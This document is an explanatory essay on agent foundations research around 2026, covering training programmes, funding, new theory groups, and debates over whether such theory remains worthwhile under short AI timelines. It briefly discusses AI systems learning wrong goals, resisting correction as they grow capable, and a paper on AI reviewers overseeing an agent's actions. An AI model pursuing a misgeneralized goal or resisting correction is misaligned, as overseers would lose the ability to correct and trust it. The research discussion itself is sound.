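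The organizers regarded alignment as pre-paradigmatic, meaning researchers had not yet agreed on its basic concepts or on what counted as progress. They argued that a beginner in such a field who has to show results within months will usually accept someone else's framing of the problem, pick a manageable part of it, and may never ask whether the framing was right. They wanted AFFINE participants to look at the whole problem for a month and told them not to work on anything in which they could expect significant progress by the end.

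Participants found this hard to believe and kept trying to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. One participant later wrote that, halfway through, the organizers called everyone together to say that far too much effort was going into presentable output. Good mentors were scarce, so AFFINE built an app on which participants could offer to explain a topic, and participants did most of the teaching themselves, often at a whiteboard. Some participants wanted to work in policy or public communication. The organizers first considered this a selection mistake but later decided to invite such people deliberately.

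In the organizers' survey a month afterwards, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. People who have recently spent a month together tend to give generous ratings, and the organizers admitted that they could not measure the freedom of thought they were trying to encourage. Because the programme discouraged output, outsiders have little besides the survey to judge it by. Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty with MIRI in 2016.

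AFFINE had hoped to keep about ten participants on for a year if it could raise the money, again without expecting new results. After the seminar, a longer fellowship was still only a plan, but AFFINE had scheduled a second seminar for January 2027. Its three core organizers were asking for enough money to pay themselves minimum wage for two months.

### Small groups and a large new one

A few small groups kept to particular lines of research. One of them, Kosoy's CORAL, looks for recruits through PIBBSS. Most of the projects she offered her 2026 fellows involved writing up an idea from her learning-theoretic agenda more rigorously than anyone had before, and perhaps proving some basic results. The best fellows might get a further paid fellowship at CORAL if funds allowed. Her agenda needs so much preparation that the six-week online course Gergely and Kōshin offered in *Announcement* covered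 only the first part of the mathematics that leads up to infra-Bayesianism.

Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads Dovetail. He wants to help give agent foundations a paradigm and, according to Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, to state the arguments for existential risk mathematically. In 2025, with a grant from ARIA, Dovetail advertised a ten-week fellowship that could lead to a year of full-time work. In April 2026 it was recruiting for another ten-week round, and the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) said applicants needed strong mathematics but no experience in AI safety.

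During a short fellowship at Dovetail, Santiago Cifuentes extended a theorem about agents that can pursue a wide range of goals almost optimally. Earlier researchers had proved that any such agent must contain a model of its environment, in the sense that someone could approximately reconstruct the environment by questioning the agent. Their proof applied only to agents that never act at random and can see everything around them. Cifuentes's version covers agents that do act at random and see only part of their surroundings. He started from a precise theorem and knew which assumptions he wanted to remove, a clear starting point that research on tiling rarely offers newcomers.

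Orthogonal, a European nonprofit, set out to develop Tamsin Leake's QACI. It expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment" within months to years, but Arb's survey later stopped listing QACI. Two of AFFINE's three core organizers came from Orthogonal.

Theory more broadly was growing much faster. On 10 June 2026 Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced a new research organization in *Sequent* because, they wrote, alignment was "not on track". Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that it brought together people from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory. Two weeks later the founders discovered that a software verification company was already called Sequent, and Irving gave the new name, Resolution, in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Coefficient Giving promised the new organization up to $160 million.

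Resolution shares one of the original aims of agent foundations, which is to find reasons for confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it. Irving and colleagues doubt that the AI companies' experiments will provide those reasons. But they plan to combine theory with experiments and to automate much of the research. The founders' backgrounds are mainly in learning theory and debate, so Resolution's size isn't evidence that work on tiling or decision theory has recovered.

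Theorists also gained a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal, which Iliad helped set up. It pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Kosoy is one of its eight senior editors. The journal lists four papers as under review, including Cifuentes's theorem. Another is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve an agent's actions even if no single reviewer is trustworthy, a question close to Demski's about when to trust a successor. Two of the four still have no reviewer.

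### Jobs for theorists

These organizations now do much of what a research institute does, apart from employing people. They also give theorists the outside feedback that Demski had missed at MIRI. Theorists can now present unfinished work at a conference, send it to paid reviewers and discuss it with people from neighbouring fields.

Long-term salaried posts are much rarer. The closest thing to one at PIBBSS was its affiliate programme, which offered a full-time salary for six months, with possible extensions to twelve or more. Dovetail's longest advertised place lasted a year. Even if the residency worked as intended, it would lead to a grant of two years at most. Benson-Tilsen, by comparison, spent about seven years at MIRI. Newer theory groups also hire for short periods. Principia, a London group that studies how neural networks learn, wanted research fellows for six months, with a chance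 of extension, according to a notice on Dellago's LessWrong page.

Iliad has an internal research team. In mid-2026 it advertised seven kinds of staff job, from operations to software engineering. Only one included original alignment research, and that job also required writing course materials and mentoring fellows. Resolution can afford to employ many more researchers, but a theorist there would probably need to work on the kind of problem Resolution works on.

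The new programmes depend heavily on people who had time to become experts before the community reorganized. Demski, for example, has mentored for both PIBBSS and AFFINE, and he learned much of what he teaches during his years as a MIRI employee. None of the new programmes supports a beginner for that long.

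## The argument over whether the work is still worth doing

The case for stopping is that agent foundations research is too slow. Powerful AI may arrive within a few years, but twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed the tiling problem, nobody had solved it for realistic agents. A theory that is unfinished when powerful AI arrives cannot protect anyone, while other work can help sooner, such as testing current models for dangerous behaviour or persuading governments to regulate AI. MIRI's leaders gave up on their team largely for this reason.

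The argument depends on three assumptions: that the quicker work could be enough, that time is short, and that an unfinished theory is worth nothing. Defenders of agent foundations have disputed all three, roughly in that order.

### Wentworth's case for exact concepts

John Wentworth wrote *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) for newcomers who could not see why engineers would need answers to questions that sound like philosophy. He began with a simple plan for aligning an AI, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train the AI to pursue the good ones. The plan can fail in two ways. People will sometimes label a bad outcome as good, so the AI learns to produce whatever looks good to them. Even with perfect labels, the AI may learn a goal that fits the labels in training but not in new situations. Wentworth compared this to evolution, which selected people for reproducing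 and ended up with people who use condoms.

Either mistake may be harmless in a weak system but becomes dangerous in a powerful one because of Goodhart's law: when people optimize hard for a measure of something they want, it stops being a good measure. In one story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded weight instead, it made lumps of steel. A very capable AI would optimize for its measure much harder than a factory manager would.

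But Wentworth thought some measures would hold up under any amount of pressure. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its secrets by radio. They might make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. That is not enough, because correlation picks up only straight-line relationships. As an illustration, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². The correlation is zero, yet anyone who receives Y = 0 knows that X = 0. The engineers should instead make the mutual information between the signals zero:

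I(X;Y) = 0 if and only if P(x,y) = P(x)P(y) for all x and y

The two signals are then statistically independent, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about X from Y, however clever the analysis. Wentworth called a formula this robust the "True Name" of a concept. He wanted True Names for optimization, goals and human values, or for substitutes such as an AI's willingness to accept correction. For example, with an exact definition of a goal, researchers could inspect a trained system to see whether it had learned the wrong one.

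Wentworth admitted that people sometimes succeed without a theory. Competition and reputation led nail makers to produce decent nails long before economists could describe markets mathematically, and one kind of encryption was secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got both markets and encryption badly wrong many times. He argued that with AI, they might not notice the mistake until it was too late to try again.

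One reader replied that how much theory people need depends on how strongly AI systems come to resist correction as they grow more capable. If the resistance is weak or comes late, ordinary engineering may be enough to catch bad behaviour and fix it, without luck or a True Name. Another reader doubted that human values have a True Name, since even the way people decide which intuitions count as values is messy.

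Wentworth gives a good reason to want exact concepts but less reason to expect that researchers will find them, because his example comes from information theory, where somebody had already found one. The example also doesn't show that researchers could find a True Name for "goal" before the deadline, since nobody knows how long that would take.

### More time, and what to do with it

David Manheim, who put out a call on LessWrong in November 2023 for people interested in mathematical alignment, had argued earlier that year that it was premature to write off the research for lack of time. He said that forecasts leaving only a few years for safety work assume governments will fail to slow AI down, and that short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed, not just theory. He also argued that regulation, monitoring and empirical methods might keep AI that roughly matches people in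 check for a decade or even two, and that theorists could use that time because the same measures would not be enough for AI far beyond human level.

Manheim added that dropping theory would free up few resources for other work, because safety research on language models was not mainly short of money and not everyone suited to the mathematics was equally suited to machine learning. The funding figures support his point about money. The $238,000 that Arb identified for three theory groups over 2023 and 2024 would have raised Redwood Research's announced funding by less than 4 per cent. His point about people is weaker, since many mathematicians who attend ILIAD work on neural networks and could presumably do more of that work.

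He also thought this research was unlikely to speed up dangerous AI. One reader was less sure, because a theory of how agents plan might help someone build a better planner. For that reason, the reader had kept several ideas private for over a year.

In June 2024 the argument turned to the purpose of a pause in AI development. The reader who had asked why MIRI would campaign for a pause but not sponsor the team added that waiting for genetically enhanced people to solve alignment was no reason to stop the research, since those people would want as much earlier work as possible. Another reader described the benefit of a pause as the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights, so a year's delay is worth little if nobody does useful alignment research during it.

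A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, including work that would be useful only if a pause happened. Its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though the staff member was glad that it existed. These views are consistent, because someone can want more time for alignment research without believing that agent foundations is a good way to use it. But neither side had much evidence about how much the theorists could achieve in, say, twenty more years.

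One supporter had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, on the grounds that its research should be ready in case AI could soon help to finish it. After talking to the researchers, the supporter concluded that they would be better off in their own organization, and so never published the letter. Ten months later someone else made much the same argument in public.

### Handing research on to AI

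Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, accepted that agent foundations might be decades from practical use if people had to do all the work, but denied that this was a reason to stop. AI may become good enough to do alignment research before it becomes uncontrollable, and people will then have to tell it what to work on. They can direct it better toward a partly developed theory, because they can give it the existing definitions, results and open problems. Without such theories, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what alignment requires. Even a few months of partial progress could therefore be useful.

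Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory. Work on reading the internals of language models, or on controlling AI that may be working against its users, is more likely to have uses of its own in the short term. His argument requires a period in which AI can do good theoretical work and people can still direct it, but it does not require long timelines.

The idea also reverses one of the field's original assumptions. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems in 2014 because they thought nobody could safely hand them over to an AI. Proofs are the safest part of the work to hand over, because people or software can check them without trusting whoever wrote them, but nobody can check a definition that way. Demski and colleagues, for instance, were not satisfied with their simplest tiling theorem, because the agent in it never has to trust a later self. An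 untrustworthy AI could produce many valid theorems like this, and only someone who understood the original problem would see what was missing.

A major concern in the discussion under Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* was whether an AI could be trusted to do the research. One critic wrote that the AI would itself be misaligned, and that safety research could not outpace capabilities research from an equal start. The critic preferred to work on regulation and called Nesov's argument "just cope". Another reader thought Nesov was assuming that an AI could help enormously without having goals of its own. Somebody replied in April 2025 that current systems already helped in this way. However, an AI able to take over a whole research programme might be quite different from those systems.

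A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory was better than nothing, but estimated that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. He added that it takes time away from policy and the safety of existing systems. He also feared that if agent foundations was on the wrong track, handing it on could entrench its mistakes. He thought it might be better to give AI less guidance, of higher quality, perhaps on research methods and how to verify results. He suspected theorists of favouring the argument because it justified what they already wanted to do.

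That suspicion may be fair, but a belief can be true even if theorists have a selfish reason to hold it. The risk of passing on mistakes is more serious. People could reduce that risk by asking the AI to criticize the theory as well as extend it. But they would then rely on the AI's judgment about what alignment requires, which Nesov wanted the theory to help them avoid.

Readers also disagreed about who would run the research. One argued that the leaders of AI companies would decide what their AI researchers worked on and would ignore theories they did not respect. This reader thought theorists should build credibility, prepare to supervise AI agents, and put off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. Another replied that outsiders could do the work themselves as long as one leading company kept selling access to its models. Others doubted that this would last, because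 companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research or stop selling models that were too useful for cyberattacks. If progress sped up enough, they warned, even a 90-day lead could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

The optimistic reply still held in 2026, because theorists outside the companies could use leading models. Resolution can buy far more help from those models than someone living on small grants can. Its founders expect theory to make automated research more productive, because a proof can rule out a bad direction without hundreds of experiments. Irving and colleagues also believe that superintelligence may be only a few years away, but they responded by starting an organization to do theory. Theorists who work on tiling would still have to find their own computing power unless Resolution broadens its programme.

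### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the odds. The numbers are only illustrative. Let a year of agent foundations research be worth 1 if timelines are long. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that they are short, in which case Charbel-Raphaël's tenfold discount applies:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28

If the chance of short timelines is 80 per cent, and the research keeps a tenth of its value when timelines are short and all of it when they are long, its expected value is 28 per cent of the original. About 71 per cent of that comes from the long-timeline case. Someone who thinks that handing work on to AI is useless would still put the value at 20 per cent. At these odds, Manheim's point that timelines are uncertain supports agent foundations more than Nesov's argument about handing work on to AI. If the chance of short timelines is 95 per cent,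 the total falls to 14.5 per cent and about two-thirds of it comes from the short-timeline case, so Nesov's argument matters most to people who are nearly sure that timelines are short.

What someone should work on depends on what else they could do, so neither total can settle it. The table compares agent foundations with safety tests on current models, using one optimistic and one pessimistic guess about the tests.

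| Project | Value if timelines are short (80%) | Value if timelines are long (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Safety tests, optimistic guess | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Safety tests, pessimistic guess | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The tests come out ahead of theory under the optimistic guess and behind under the pessimistic one, even though the discount on theory is the same in both cases. Someone who agrees with Wentworth that approximate methods will break down in very capable systems would lean toward the pessimistic guess. Personal skills matter too, since a good logician may be a poor tester of language models. Charbel-Raphaël offered the factor of ten as a rough judgment and did not derive it.

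### The dispute over Altair's essay

All of this assumes that agent foundations is making progress toward something real. Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, tried to explain what kind of research it is in his August 2025 LessWrong essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. Like a scientist, he wants to understand something in the real world, but he works almost entirely by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. People often asked him what experiments he planned, and he found it hard even to think of a relevant one.

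Altair's first reason is that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and building one to experiment on could be fatal. More importantly, he thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but have not yet understood it. His model is the theory of computation, where people who had the idea of a computing machine could work out a great deal about what any such machine can do without first inventing the transistor.

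An anonymous critic attacked nearly every step of the argument in a long reply. The critic wrote that mathematicians can build endless elegant theories, most of which will never describe anything outside mathematics. People remember the few that turned out to be useful, which makes the method look better than it is. Scientists find out which theories fit by running experiments. The critic added that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like, and that anyone can easily test a theory on the models. If a theory applies to neither, the critic saw little reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI, which may be just as messy inside. The critic also suspected that computation was a lucky case, an intuitive idea that happened to have a neat mathematical form.

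Another reader, aysja, defended reasoning from first principles, citing examples such as Einstein's thought experiments on relativity and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be made of an "aperiodic crystal". Aysja added that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a few great theoretical successes can justify many failures. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists later checked them against observations.

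Altair said the critic had read too much into his remark, because by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched the world, but he had no finished theory to test yet. He had been working for a little over three years and would not be surprised to need several more. His whole purpose was to reduce the risk from AI, so he would eventually have to apply whatever he found.

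Nate Showell compared the field to string theory. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has criticized string theorists for studying energies that no experiment can reach, and Showell thought agent foundations researchers had similarly protected their work from testing by studying idealized superintelligent systems. Altair replied that this was a misconception. He said he was trying to understand agency in general, and wanted a theory that "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". Showell said he would like to see such predictions.

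Cole Wyeth offered one, his earlier prediction that language models, without any extra training, would come reasonably close to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. An experiment apparently supported the prediction, though he called the connection "very loose". The prediction is also about learning rather than goals or trust. Santiago Cifuentes's theorem about agents' models of their environment comes closer to what Showell wanted, because its assumptions are nearer to the conditions that real agents face. But someone would still have to show that a particular AI system meets those assumptions.

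Altair's comparison with computing helped his case less than he thought, because Alan Turing is a better example of mathematics that became useful by accident than of a planned effort to understand a future technology. Altair had written that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. One reader had the impression that Turing's work on computers grew out of his theory, and another recalled that Turing had designed the theory to settle a question in pure mathematics. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. Mateusz Bagiński, who was sympathetic to Altair, suggested that agents might be more like living organisms or economies, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to discover much of the behaviour by observation or simulation.

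The critic had quoted Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who once argued that people who think about intelligence by analogy with physics expect too much neatness. About a month later, Ngo joined the discussion and said he had changed his mind "dramatically" and now largely held the view he used to criticize. He didn't cite a new result that had persuaded him, so his change of mind is better evidence that informed people can disagree than that Altair is right.

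The question was still open in 2026. In June one writer argued that it made no sense to ask for more "empirical grounding", because either agency has a self-contained theory, as computation does, or it doesn't and experimenters should study something else. A reader objected that a theory meant to solve alignment must at least describe present-day examples of the problem. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, from the same month, complained that none of the field's progress made its goal feel closer, but admitted that nobody had a principled argument that the goal was impossible.

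In 2022, Wentworth had proposed a stricter standard than the one Altair was working to. He wrote that the "acid test" of a True Name was to show both mathematically and empirically that systems fitting the definition behave as expected. By that standard, Altair can reasonably postpone experiments until he has a definition, but he will eventually need to run them.

### Whether AI can take up the work

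In March 2026 someone asked on LessWrong whether anybody was using AI for agent foundations. A theorist who works with David Lorell answered in *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* that Lorell tried to pass something to a language model about once a day. The theorist said the models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes combine a few of them into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything new they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. When asked later about two newer models, Fable and Sol, the theorist said both were better at what earlier models could partly do, but that the "jury's still out" on new theory.

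Demski was more enthusiastic by the summer. AFFINE's organizers quoted him as saying that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 was past "some sort of tipping point", because he could now "just keep going and keep making progress" with it. These are personal impressions of different models, used on different problems. Demski may also be getting more out of AI because he has spent years on his problems and can quickly tell when an answer is wrong.

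The organizers distinguished between solving a precisely stated problem and working out which problem to state. They argued that AI was improving quickly at solving stated problems because developers can easily check and reward a correct proof or a working program. They had found Fable a large improvement over Claude 4.8 in technical mathematics. A good new way of framing a question is harder to reward, and harder for people to judge if they could not have come up with it themselves. The organizers expected alignment research to depend more and more on people who could find the right questions, a skill they hoped to teach at their seminar.

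Tiling falls on the harder side of this distinction because nobody has stated the problem precisely enough for everyone to agree on what counts as a solution. This is partly because it is hard to say what it means for one agent to trust another. If theorists can turn such questions into exact conjectures, AI may be able to settle some of them much faster than people could. That would remove much of the slowness that the case for stopping depends on, though the same systems would presumably also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

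Some researchers who study agents already divide the work in this way. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), posted in October by a researcher whom Ngo mentored, treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game to explain how someone can sabotage their own plans. The researcher had introduced the idea with a simple model in an earlier post, and developed the new post's mathematics with substantial help from AI.
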